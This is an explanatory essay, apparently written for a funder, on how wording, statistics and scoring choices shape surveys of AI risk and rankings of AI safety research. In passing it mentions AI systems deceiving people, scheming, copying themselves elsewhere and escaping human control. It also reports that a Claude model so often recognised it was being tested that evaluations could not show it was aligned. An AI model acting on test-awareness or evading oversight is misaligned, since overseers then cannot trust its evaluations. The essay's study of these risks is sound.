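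The definition does contain values, but so does any measure that a funder could use to set priorities. A funder can still avoid hiding those values inside a probability. If a survey asks for the chance of losing "most of humanity's potential", each person will answer with their own idea of potential, and the average will mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about ethics. It is better to ask how likely each outcome is and let users of the survey decide how much value each outcome would destroy. In the example above, someone who thinks stagnation destroys 90% of the future's value would calculate an expected loss of 9%, well above the 2% from extinction, while someone who thinks it destroys 5% would calculate 0.5%.

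### What happened when surveys changed the question

The best evidence on wording comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. It ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*.

Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found in the 2023 survey that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Three of the questions concerned human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and each participant saw at most one of them.

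| Cause named in the question | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

The 100-year limit changes the question, so a lower mean makes sense. The result for loss of control is inconsistent, because extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances and can't be more likely than all kinds put together. Yet the loss-of-control question had a mean 3.2 points higher and a median twice as high. If the two groups were otherwise alike, chance would produce a gap that large in the means less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey showed the same pattern, with means of 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for AI advances in general, though only about 150 people answered each version.

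The 2023 participants also answered a question about the long-run effects of machines that can outperform people at every task. They divided 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of "extremely bad". That category got a mean of 9%, less than the 16.2% in the table, even though it covers other terrible outcomes and the question assumed that such machines will exist. The format may have lowered the answers, because dividing 100% among outcomes makes people think about good ones too. But some participants may have thought that humans could lose power permanently without the result being extremely bad, in which case the two questions weren't about the same thing.

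AI Impacts collected answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the mean answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 18.3%, and the median was 10%. Across all three wordings, the mean answer from 1,489 people was 18.2%. The other two wordings must therefore have averaged about 18% between them, although one could have been higher and the other lower.

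The choice of statistic also matters. The median for the general question rose from 5% to 10% in a year, while the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump when a few of them move from 5% to 10%. With all three wordings combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached 10%.

The same survey produced a much larger inconsistency about dates. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when machines could automate every *occupation*, they gave a date of 2098. Machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. A funder who relies on the 2042 date will probably rank powerful AI above slower threats, while one who relies on the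 2098 date may decide to put off work on AI.

Even asking for a date rather than a probability can change a forecast. In 2023, some participants named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others estimated the chance that this would happen within a fixed number of years, and their answers implied that it would take 34 years to reach a 50% chance.

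Who answers can matter more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the general extinction question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, over three times the 2023 survey's figure. But the audience had chosen to attend, the question included an added remark about "unimpeded" development, people picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the 2023 survey. We can't tell from one comparison how much each of these contributed.

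Polls that describe risk in words instead of numbers also leave the probabilities open to interpretation. In September 2026, pollsters working for Politico surveyed 2,064 US adults. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. If "almost certainly" means 95%, "significant" means 40% and "moderate" means 15%, and everyone else puts the risk at zero, the average is 28%. If "significant" instead means 10% and "moderate" means 2%, the average is 19%. The poll can show that many people are worried, but a funder can't use it to compare AI with another risk unless people rated both in the same words.

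### Splitting a risk into named parts

People usually give a higher total probability to a list of specific possibilities than to a single description that covers them all. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. A person asked to judge the chance of "an AI catastrophe" may think of one or two scenarios. If the question lists a cyberattack on power grids, an engineered virus, a military accident and a takeover, they have to consider each one, including some they might have forgotten, and naming each possibility also makes it easier to imagine.

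Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with support theory. On their account, people judge how much support they can find for a *description* of an event, so the same event can seem more likely when it is described in more detail. This would explain why naming the loss of control raised the estimates in AI Impacts' surveys.

The higher total can be more accurate if the list reminds people of a possibility they had forgotten, such as military accidents. But a list can also push the total too high, because people rarely write down a number below 1%. If someone gives 1% to each of twenty mutually exclusive possibilities, the total is 20%, even if most of them should have been given one in a million.

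Splitting a risk into several kinds raises its total estimated probability but often lowers its place in a ranking. Suppose a panel puts AI catastrophe at 10% and engineered pandemics at 8%, so AI ranks first. If the next survey divides AI catastrophe into four separate kinds and the panel gives each 4%, the AI total rises to 16%, but pandemics now top the list. A funder who adds up the parts will conclude that AI is the larger risk, while one who looks only at the ranking will conclude that pandemics are.

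In the MIT Delphi study, for example, 26.8% of experts named weapons and cyberattacks among their top three worries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The share was 23.5% for power centralisation, 22.1% for disinformation and influence, and 21.6% each for dangerous capabilities and the loss of consensus reality (people no longer agreeing on basic facts).

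The way categories are drawn up strongly affects which one comes first. If disinformation and the loss of consensus reality had been a single category, between 22.1% and 43.7% of the experts would have named it, depending on how many had named both. If the two choices were independent, the figure would be about 39%, enough for first place. But merging weapons with dangerous capabilities would give about 43% on the same assumption, which would put weapons back in first place.

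The study's five-level scale of harm could also have affected the estimates, because people who have to divide a total tend towards equal shares. An expert with no idea what to expect might put 20 of their 100 points on each level, and the panel's highest estimates for catastrophe were about 21%. This doesn't prove that the scale produced those estimates, since AI Impacts' participants also divided up 100% and gave "extremely bad" only 9% on average. Researchers could test the scale's effect by giving half of a panel a scale with more levels below catastrophe and comparing the answers.

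### Labels

The label on a list can change what people think the list is about, even if its items stay the same. Greaves has some sympathy with people who dislike calling a catastrophe "existential" when it doesn't threaten anyone's existence, though she keeps the term for continuity. Respondents who have read Bostrom will include dictatorships, but those who take the word literally will leave them out.

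In his notes on existential risk, Michael Nielsen calls "probability of doom" a "conceptual hazard", meaning that merely using the concept may lead people into mistakes. He had heard people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if their own choices couldn't change the outcome.

The International Conference on Machine Learning lists one survey as "Expert Survey: AI Safety & Security Research Priorities", but the published report has "AI Reliability & Security" in its title. Changing the title couldn't alter the answers that 53 experts had already given about 105 areas of technical research, but it could affect who reads the results and which budget pays for the work. Someone in charge of a "reliability" budget might fund better monitoring of AI systems but see no reason to consider extinction.

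Changing the word in the questionnaire might also have changed the answers. Some experts might reasonably have rated an area differently because "safety" and "reliability" are different goals. Others might have had the same goal in mind but been biased by the word's associations. A researcher could separate these effects by giving everyone the same written definition of the goal and varying only the title.

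### Testing a ranking before using it

A funder can start by defining the outcome in enough detail that two people would agree on whether it had happened. For a mass-casualty event, this means specifying the number of deaths, the period and how far AI must have contributed. The funder should also state whether the estimate assumes new regulation. Power concentration is harder to define this way, but not impossible. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Forecasters can eventually check this prediction, but it wouldn't cover an AI company gaining control of a country while elections carried on as before. A funder who relied on it would have a clearer question but would leave out part of what they care about.

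Next, the funder can ask about the same outcome in several ways. Half the panel might give percentages and the other half odds, such as 1 in 500. Some might estimate the whole risk before its parts, and others the reverse. If a panel gives extinction from any cause 5% and extinction from loss of control 8%, the estimates are inconsistent because the first risk includes the second. The funder can then ask the panel to reconsider before anyone uses the numbers. Each version should go first to a different group, because people who remember their earlier answers may make the later ones match.

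A funder that has each person's responses can regroup the answers with almost no extra work, merging similar risks and splitting broad ones, then count how often the order changes. It helps if someone else draws up the alternative groups, since the person who wrote the list will probably find its categories natural.

Suppose the funder compares the three proposals, on alignment, concentrated power and digital minds, using different definitions, answer formats and groupings. If alignment comes first every time, the funder can be fairly confident that the wording didn't cause that. If concentrated power's rank changes with the answer format, the estimates are unreliable and the funder should get better ones. But digital minds might come last when the panel counts human deaths and first when it counts lost value. A better survey won't settle that, because the funder still has to decide how much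 the interests of digital minds should count.

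## How AI safety research directions are ranked

Even with a perfect ranking of AI risks, the funder wouldn't know which research to pay for. Saeri and colleagues, who ran the Delphi study of AI risks, suggest a separate study of how effective and tractable the possible remedies are. Other researchers have compared AI safety research directions, such as dangerous-capability evaluation (testing what harm an AI system could do) and interpretability (working out how a system arrives at its outputs).

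### From a research result to a lower risk

A research grant reduces risk only if the researchers find something that works, AI companies adopt it in time, it affects whether a catastrophe happens, and nobody else would have found it soon enough.

Suppose there is a 5% risk that AI systems escape human control. A team has a 20% chance of finding a better way to catch AI systems that deceive people, and if it succeeds, there is a 30% chance that companies will use the method. There is a 40% chance that nobody else would have found it in time. If companies use it, the risk falls by a twentieth. The grant then reduces the risk by:

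0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00006

That is 6 in 100,000. Doubling either the chance of a discovery or the chance of adoption would double this figure, so the funder may do better to help get an existing method into use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. For AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, it says the science is fairly mature and the main obstacle is getting companies to apply it.

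Research can also increase risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the team's findings help companies release dangerous systems sooner, and that this would raise the risk by 1 in 1,000. The expected harm is then 10 in 100,000, which is more than the grant's expected benefit. The grant would break even if the chance were 6%, but nobody can estimate such a figure to within a few percentage points. This uncertainty can change whether the funder should make the grant at all, while uncertainty about the other links only changes how valuable the grant is.

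### Critch's scores for ten research areas

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, considered most of these links when he gave ten areas marks out of ten. He scored how helpful each area was to "existential safety", meaning the prevention of AI risks at least as bad as human extinction. He also scored how much the area would teach someone who wanted to think about such risks, and how neglected it had been in 2015, was in 2020 and would be in 2030. He described the scores as entirely subjective. These are six of the ten:

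| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

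The two lowest-ranked areas, out-of-distribution robustness and preference learning, are close to what many people mean by AI safety. The first aims to make AI work reliably in conditions that differ from its training, and the second aims to teach it what people want. Critch gave them 1 out of 10 because companies need both to sell products. He expected progress in these areas to bring powerful AI into use sooner, which would leave less time to negotiate treaties about it. He thought the same of most alignment research, except for what it teaches the people who do it.

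Critch gave high ratings to work that would help society govern AI, such as computational social choice, which studies algorithms that combine many people's preferences into a group decision. He expected that once everyone had AI systems that did what they wanted, events would move too fast for people to monitor, so society would need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account. Interpretability could help institutions that rely on AI understand one another well enough to cooperate.

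Agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they make decisions, got a low mark for helpfulness and the highest mark for educational value. Critch favored studying the basics because society will repeat the same kinds of AI operation an enormous number of times. To be just 55% sure that a million operations will all be safe, we have to be 99.99994% sure of each one. But the theory could also help advertisers manipulate people, so he recommended applying it to areas like social choice and interpretability.

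Critch also argued that governments rarely require something that looks impossible. If the technique a law would need is ten years away, companies can easily argue that the law is unreasonable. That argument is harder to make if researchers have already published a partial solution. He therefore advised computer scientists to work out what the public will demand of AI over the next 10 to 30 years and to start on the solutions early.

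Critch didn't combine his marks into one score. If we multiply helpfulness by neglect, accountability comes first in 2020 with 56, and interpretability is second with 48. On his forecasts for 2030, accountability still leads with 40, but interpretability falls to 16 and ties for fifth among the ten areas. Critch expected companies to take up interpretability because it would help them develop products faster. So a funder planning a ten-year programme could rank the areas differently from one making a two-year grant, even if they agreed about how helpful each area was.

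### Would better research only bring AI sooner?

In the comments, Paul Christiano challenged the low marks. He suspected Critch was assuming that companies release a product once it reaches a fixed level of reliability, in which case robustness research would only change the release date. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed.

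The two assumptions give different results. Suppose an AI system scores 40 for reliability and 40 for speed, and both rise by 5 points a year. Robustness research immediately adds 10 points to reliability. If the company releases the system when reliability reaches 50, the research brings the release forward by two years, and the system is no more reliable at release. If the company instead waits for the two scores to add up to 100, the research brings the release forward by only one year, and reliability at release is 55 instead of 50. Whether the research is worth funding then depends on how dangerous it is to release the system a year earlier and how much safer the extra 5 points make it.

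Critch confirmed that he was making roughly the first assumption, because he thought reliability mattered so much to companies that one could treat it as the only factor. Neither he nor Christiano offered evidence of how companies decide. A researcher could check, for example, whether companies have released products at similar levels of reliability after faster and slower periods of robustness research.

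Christiano also defended alignment research, arguing that if AI developers can better control what their systems try to do, those systems are less likely to pursue goals that nobody wants. Critch replied that giving every person an obedient AI system doesn't automatically make society safer, and could make it worse. He thought existential catastrophe was more likely to come from how AI systems and institutions interact than from any single system disobeying its makers.

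Critch's low mark for alignment research depends much less on this disagreement about the causes of catastrophe than on his belief that such research speeds up the release of powerful AI. Someone who thinks disobedient AI accounts for 30% of the risk instead of 80% should value alignment research a bit less than half as much. That difference alone might move it down a few places, but not from near the top to near the bottom.

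Daniel Filan, another commenter, was concerned about the other end of the table, objecting that many of the things people demand of companies are unjust or useless. An established company might persuade a regulator to adopt rules that mainly keep out competitors, and research that made those rules easier to enforce wouldn't make anyone safer. The funder would therefore need to judge the demand as well as the research.

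### A survey of 53 experts

One person's ratings of research directions depend heavily on that person's theory of how AI will go wrong. *Expert Survey* (May 2025), by Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and seven colleagues, divided technical research on the reliability and security of AI into 105 areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of the 515 researchers invited to assess these areas replied. They rated only areas they knew, about ten each, so the average area had about five raters.

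The experts said how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement on importance was that solving the area's main problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. The statement on tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and his colleagues multiplied the two averages to get what they called a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. These areas came top:

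| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
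| Tests for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Practical work on testing and monitoring ranked high, while the theory of machine learning ranked low. All the areas that study how several AI systems interact ranked in the top 30.

Some areas scored well on importance but badly on tractability. The largest gap was for access control, limiting who and what can reach a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, and ranked 44th. Securing the hardware and software supply chain scored 4.57 and 3.00, and stopping AI systems from copying themselves elsewhere scored 4.00 and 2.75. The low tractability scores mean only that the experts doubted $10 million over two years would achieve much, so O'Brien and his colleagues recommend several of these areas to funders who can spend more over a longer period. Our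 funder has $30 million and would need to know what that amount could achieve, which the experts didn't estimate.

The promise score also covers only some of the links between research and risk. The importance statement is worded as if the solutions will be put into practice, so an area can get full marks even if companies would never adopt the results. Neither statement mentions harm the research might do. One respondent worried that predicting new abilities, the top-ranked area, would help developers build more dangerous systems.

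The importance score doesn't measure long-term value either. "Severe harm" meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage, a far lower threshold than the Delphi study set for a catastrophe. An expert who strongly agreed that one area would prevent an accident that kills 200 people, and that another would prevent human extinction, would give both areas a 5.

Two of the funder's three proposals don't appear in the ranking. O'Brien and his colleagues left out policy work. They also didn't rank 29 technical areas, including research on ways to limit the concentration of power in AI, because fewer than three people had rated their importance or tractability. None of the 105 areas was specifically about the welfare of digital minds. The closest was whole-brain emulation, or copying a human brain in software, which also had too few raters. So did accountability, which tied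 for the highest helpfulness rating in Critch's table. A missing score only shows that few of the 53 experts worked on the subject or chose to rate it.

Much of the list came from people who wrote well-known papers in each area, because O'Brien and his colleagues invited them first. These people know their subjects but may overrate them. All but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one area 4 or more on both questions. O'Brien and his colleagues take this as a sign of broad optimism, but we would also expect it if people think well of their own fields. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can check which explanation is right.

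### How much one mark can change

First place rests on three people's marks for importance and four people's marks for tractability. All three gave importance a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, the average would have been 4.67 and the score would have been:

4.67 × 4.25 = 19.83

That would have put the area third. If one of the four tractability marks had also been a point lower, the area would have scored 4.67 × 4.00 = 18.67 and come fifth. The area now in sixth place, which is about uncovering abilities that AI systems hide or that nobody has yet measured, scored 18.59. If two of the three importance marks had been a point lower, with tractability unchanged, the top-ranked area would have dropped to sixth.

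The fourth-place rank of AI agent oversight is more secure. Nine people rated the area on each question, and they mostly agreed. If one rater had scored its importance a point lower, its total would have fallen from 19.70 to 19.23, and it would still have ranked fourth.

We can also estimate how often a different group of experts would reverse the order. Suppose experts' marks for an area typically differ from their average by 0.8 points, which is less disagreement than the survey found in many areas. With so few raters, the first area's score would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. If we treat the errors as independent and ignore the limit of 5 on each mark, the fifth-ranked area would deserve a higher score than the first about 29% of the time, and the fifteenth about 12% of the time. The last area, on how training algorithms search for good solutions, scored 4.67 and would almost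 never overtake the first.

The survey gives the funder good reason to prefer the top few areas to the bottom few, but little reason to prefer the first to the fifth. O'Brien and his colleagues ask readers to treat the results as a rough guide.

The areas are also broad enough to hide large differences between projects. Critch gave interpretability a single mark, but *Expert Survey* divides it into several areas. Checking whether interpretability methods work came 13th, while tracing particular features and circuits inside a model came 60th. Even those areas contain many methods. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists an update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which reported disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, a tool for picking out concepts inside a model, and gave research on them lower priority. A funder would have learned little about that method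 from a high ranking for interpretability.

### Multiplying answers on a five-point scale

The promise score has another problem, which more raters wouldn't fix. The numbers from 1 to 5 are ordinal, meaning they show that "strongly agree" is more than "agree" but not how much more. Multiplying them nevertheless treats 4 as exactly twice 2.

Suppose everyone gives area A a 4 for both importance and tractability, and gives area B a 5 for importance and a 3 for tractability. Multiplying the scores puts A ahead, 16 to 15. But if the five possible answers stand for benefits of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, A scores 30 × 30 = 900 and B scores 100 × 10 = 1,000, so B is ahead even though no one's answers have changed.

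Starting the scale at 1 also causes a problem. If every expert strongly agreed that an area was important but strongly disagreed that money would help, the area would score 5 × 1 = 5. The experts would be saying that a grant to that area would achieve nothing, yet it would rank above the area that came last in the survey. A scale that started at 0 would avoid this.

It is also unclear what strong agreement measures. One expert might be certain that an area would reduce risk by 2%, consider that significant, and strongly agree. Another might think it has a 50% chance of reducing risk by 20% and otherwise would do nothing, and only agree. The second expert gives the lower rating despite expecting five times as much risk reduction.

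Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, tried to account for the unequal distances between marks. They asked 14 experts to rate, from 1 to 5, the importance of projects that would protect AI systems from attack or protect people from attacks that use AI. Before averaging the marks, they converted them to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 respectively, based on how their scoring guide had described each one.

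The change of scale can reverse the order of two projects. If ten experts all give a project 4, its average is 4.0 on the old scale and 10 on the new one. If two experts give another project 5 and the other eight give it 3, its average is only 3.4 on the old scale, but 20.8 on the new one. The second project moves ahead because two people were enthusiastic about it. That is right if the best projects are ten times as good as the next best, but it also lets two overconfident experts decide the order.

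### Importance and cost-effectiveness in AI security

Gekker and colleagues produced two rankings of the same 68 projects. The first used importance alone. For the second, seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and researchers counted the existing efforts to do it. The cost-effectiveness score was:

importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term divides the credit equally among the existing efforts and the new one. A project that scores 40 for importance and 4 for effort has a cost-effectiveness of 10 if nobody is working on it, and 2 if four groups already are.

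A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance, while a hub for AI security tools and teaching materials ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Only two projects made the top ten of both lists: sharing information about threats and incidents, and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents. A funder who chose the top ten projects by importance would have missed eight of the ten that the same team considered most cost-effective.

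The divisor is a reasonable attempt to account for work that would happen anyway, but a small mistake in it can change a score a lot. If the researchers found no existing efforts on a project but overlooked one, the project's score is twice what it should be. The formula also counts a small team and a large government programme as one effort each, if both are big enough to make substantial progress.

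Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI security. They could gain from the paper's recommendations, which rank standards for security testing by simulated attack second for cost-effectiveness. They disclosed this, and RAND, the research organisation that worked with them, asked independent reviewers to look for bias. The use of experts' scores for importance and effort limited the authors' influence on the ranking, but Irregular's researchers had helped design the method.

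### What leaders in existential risk would give more money

None of these rankings compares technical research with other ways of reducing risk, but a February 2026 survey did. Its organisers asked people due to attend a summit for leaders of existential risk work whether the community should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Of those who responded, 59 agreed to have their answers published.

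The clearest result was for work on the risk of people using AI to take over, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. It averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it. Work to improve the future if humanity survives, called "better futures", averaged +0.51. Work on takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on this work, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

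Respondents could also pick up to three fields that most needed significantly more money or people. They most often picked advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research came tenth of 14, with 15% picking it.

The leaders were judging where *extra* resources should go, so their answers don't imply that they thought misaligned AI was a small risk. Someone can think a problem is the most important one and still believe that it already gets its share of resources. This makes their answers more useful to a funder than a ranking of risks, and it suggests that the funder should take the proposal on concentrated power seriously.

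The question was ambiguous, though. One critic pointed out that some people probably assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one problem meant less for another, while others may have wanted more for every problem. Suppose 30 people assumed a fixed budget and gave misaligned AI −1, while 29 assumed a growing one and gave it +1. The average would be about −0.02, even though the two groups might disagree only about what the question meant.

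The same critic thought the organisers had produced an echo chamber by inviting people partly because they shared a particular outlook, and then recommending memos that promoted work on takeovers by people using AI. One organiser agreed that this could have influenced some answers but thought the effect was small. He said that attendees' own votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading any, although he didn't have full data.

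The organisers could test this by comparing answers from before and after the memos went up. Even if the answers matched, the choice of guests would affect the results. People who believe AI poses little risk, or that it is decades away, are less likely to lead organisations that work on existential risk, and so less likely to attend. The survey is good evidence of what one influential group wants, but weaker evidence of which work would reduce risk most.

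### Priorities without a ranking

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a conference in April 2025, lists priorities without ranking them. It sorts technical research into three types: development (building trustworthy AI systems), assessment (measuring their risks) and control (monitoring them and intervening after release). The three are meant to provide defence in depth, so that each layer catches some of the failures that get past the others.

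The 2026 version has over 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI companies, universities and governments. Bengio and colleagues added a fourth category, societal resilience, because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention wasn't enough. They also list urgent research for seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to mental health, but they don't say which area matters most or what to drop if money runs short. Rival countries and companies can agree on an unranked list much more easily, but the funder still has to decide how to divide $30 million.

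Defence in depth is a better reason to list research directions without ranking them. The value of one direction depends on what other safeguards exist, and a ranking that scores each direction separately can't show this. Suppose tests catch 90% of dangerous systems and monitoring catches 90% of the rest, so that 1% get through. Improving the tests from 90% to 95% would stop another 5% of dangerous systems if there were no monitoring, but only another 0.5% with monitoring.

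The 2026 report also shows how quickly priorities can go out of date. Several of the top areas in the survey by O'Brien and his colleagues were tests of what AI systems can do. Since then, some systems have learned to recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research found that one version of Anthropic's Claude did this so much that its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence that the model was aligned. This makes research on better tests more important but also harder, so its promise score could go up or down.

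### What agreement between rankings would show

Some conclusions appear in more than one list. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model while it runs, came fourth for importance in the ranking by Gekker and colleagues but missed their top ten for cost-effectiveness. In the earlier survey, it scored 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability, so both groups thought it important but difficult. Sharing incident reports is on both of Gekker's lists, and Bengio and colleagues include it among five priorities that cut across all seven policy areas.

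Another of those five priorities is hardware that would let companies or countries prove they are keeping their promises about AI, but the nearest area in *Expert Survey* came only 49th of 76. It was also among the ten areas on which the experts disagreed most.

As with the rankings of risks, agreement counts for less if people didn't reach their views independently. Suppose two experts each have a 70% chance of correctly choosing the better of two research areas. If they judge independently and choose the same one, the chance that they are right is:

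0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84%

If both are only repeating the same report, their agreement adds nothing and the chance is still 70%. The rankings here are only partly independent. Bengio and colleagues drew on other recent attempts to set research priorities. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave feedback on O'Brien's survey and co-wrote the security ranking.

Even if groups agreed independently, their agreement would show only that a research area does well on the questions they answered. If two groups both find that testing AI systems for cyberattack abilities is a good way to prevent $10 billion of damage, that is a reason to fund the testing for that purpose. Funding it for the sake of the long-term future would need a further argument, such as that the same tests would give us warning of systems capable of taking over.

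Funders can check some of the links between research and risk. Five years after a grant, they can usually find out whether the team got a result, whether companies adopted it, and whether another group published the same thing a few months later. They can also compare Critch's forecasts of neglect for 2030 with how many people are working in each area that year. If high-ranking areas regularly produced methods that nobody used, funders would have good reason to give adoption more weight next time.

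## Allocating money and people by one score

Checks like these take years, but the funder has to divide the $30 million now. It could score every proposal in the same unit, such as how much the proposal would lower existential risk, and put each dollar where it adds most to the total.

### What a common unit is good for

A common unit exposes hidden trade-offs. Suppose the funder pays $5 million for work that should lower existential risk by 5 in a million, and in the same month refuses to pay $2 million for work that should lower it by 10 in a million. The first grant costs $1 million for each one-in-a-million reduction, while the second would have cost $200,000. If one reviewer had simply called the first proposal "promising" and another had called the second "speculative", perhaps nobody would have noticed this difference.

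Colleagues can also correct a number more easily than a description such as "high impact." If a grant officer gives a project a 20% chance of success, a colleague can ask how many similar projects succeeded, change the figure to 5% and see whether the decision changes.

People with different values can sometimes use the same unit. One person may expect 10²⁰ future people and another 10⁴⁰, so they disagree enormously about the value of preventing extinction. But if both think preventing extinction matters more than anything else the money could do, they will choose the same grant. Sharing a unit works less well if they disagree about how long the time of perils will last.

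### The price of a small reduction in risk

In 2021, members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, discussed how much they should pay to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. Several answers were between about $50 million and $150 million. Another was $1 billion, and a deliberately conservative benchmark at a large foundation implied $20 billion. The funder's $30 million would lower existential risk by 60 in a million at the lowest of these prices and by 0.15 in a million at the highest. The answers differ partly because some people estimated what a reduction costs now, while others estimated the most it would be worth paying, which can be far more.

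One participant first estimated that $50 million of well-directed money would comfortably buy the reduction. They halved the figure after asking themselves whether they would take that much away from existing work in exchange for it.

Even a rough price can settle some questions. Ord's estimate of the existential risk from asteroids and comets was 1 in a million. At $100 million per 0.01 points, removing all of that risk would be worth $1 million, so a billion-dollar deflection programme would be a poor buy for this purpose. (Governments may want one anyway, to protect cities from smaller asteroids.)

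With a price, we can also tell when someone who cares only about people alive today should agree with a longtermist. If every existential catastrophe killed all 8 billion of us, reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 lives in expectation. That is $125 per life if the reduction costs $100 million and $25,000 if it costs $20 billion, compared with about $5,000 for the best global health charities. The two would start to disagree at around $4 billion, which is well within the range of answers.

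Some people count in microdooms instead. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so 0.01 percentage points equals 100 microdooms. One simple model estimates how many microdooms an extra AI safety worker averts. It assumes that a field of 100,000 people would lower risk by 20 percentage points, and that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of people. In this model, if 350 people already work in the field, the next one averts 49 microdooms. The figure falls to 17 if the field already has 1,000 people, which is 80,000 Hours' estimate for alignment and control.

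Estimates from other versions of the model range from 10 microdooms for an extra person to 286 for the average existing one. The 286 comes from dividing an assumed reduction of 10 percentage points among 350 people. We can't use these models to find out whether AI safety work lowers the risk, because they assume how much it does. They are more useful for seeing how the value of adding another person falls as the field grows.

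### Counting research years

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and tries to bring more people into the field, commissioned models that measure programmes in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) instead of estimating existential risk. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). Work by a stronger researcher or on a more relevant topic counts for more, and work in later years counts for less. A programme's benefit is the number of QARYs people would produce with it minus the number they would produce without it.

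These are some of the results, which the modellers described as tentative. NeurIPS is a large annual AI conference.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas (a fellowship for young students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

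A funder can count the people who changed their research topic after a workshop much more easily than it can find out whether the workshop made extinction less likely. The funder can also see which assumptions matter. The models treat research as losing 20% of its value for each year it is delayed, on the grounds that early work shapes a young field. A year of research today is then worth about six years of research done eight years from now, when a student might be finishing a PhD. Someone who thinks the best work has to wait for more advanced AI might instead assume that research gains 20% a year, which would make a year today worth only 0.23 of a year then. The two views differ by a factor of 26, which could easily reverse the ranking of a programme for students and one for professionals.

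The weight for relevance is at least as important. The modellers also scored an imaginary prize competition with less prize money and a more relevant topic, how to stop AI systems from seeking power. It gained 490 QARYs instead of 26, so almost all of its value came from somebody's judgement of the topic's relevance.

QARYs are a proxy for a proxy, and they count only research. A law requiring every AI company to adopt an existing safety method would score zero, as would the lobbying that got it passed. If the funder used QARYs for all three proposals, the teams working on concentrated power and digital minds would get credit only for any research they did, however much their policy work achieved.

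### Why one score needn't pick one project

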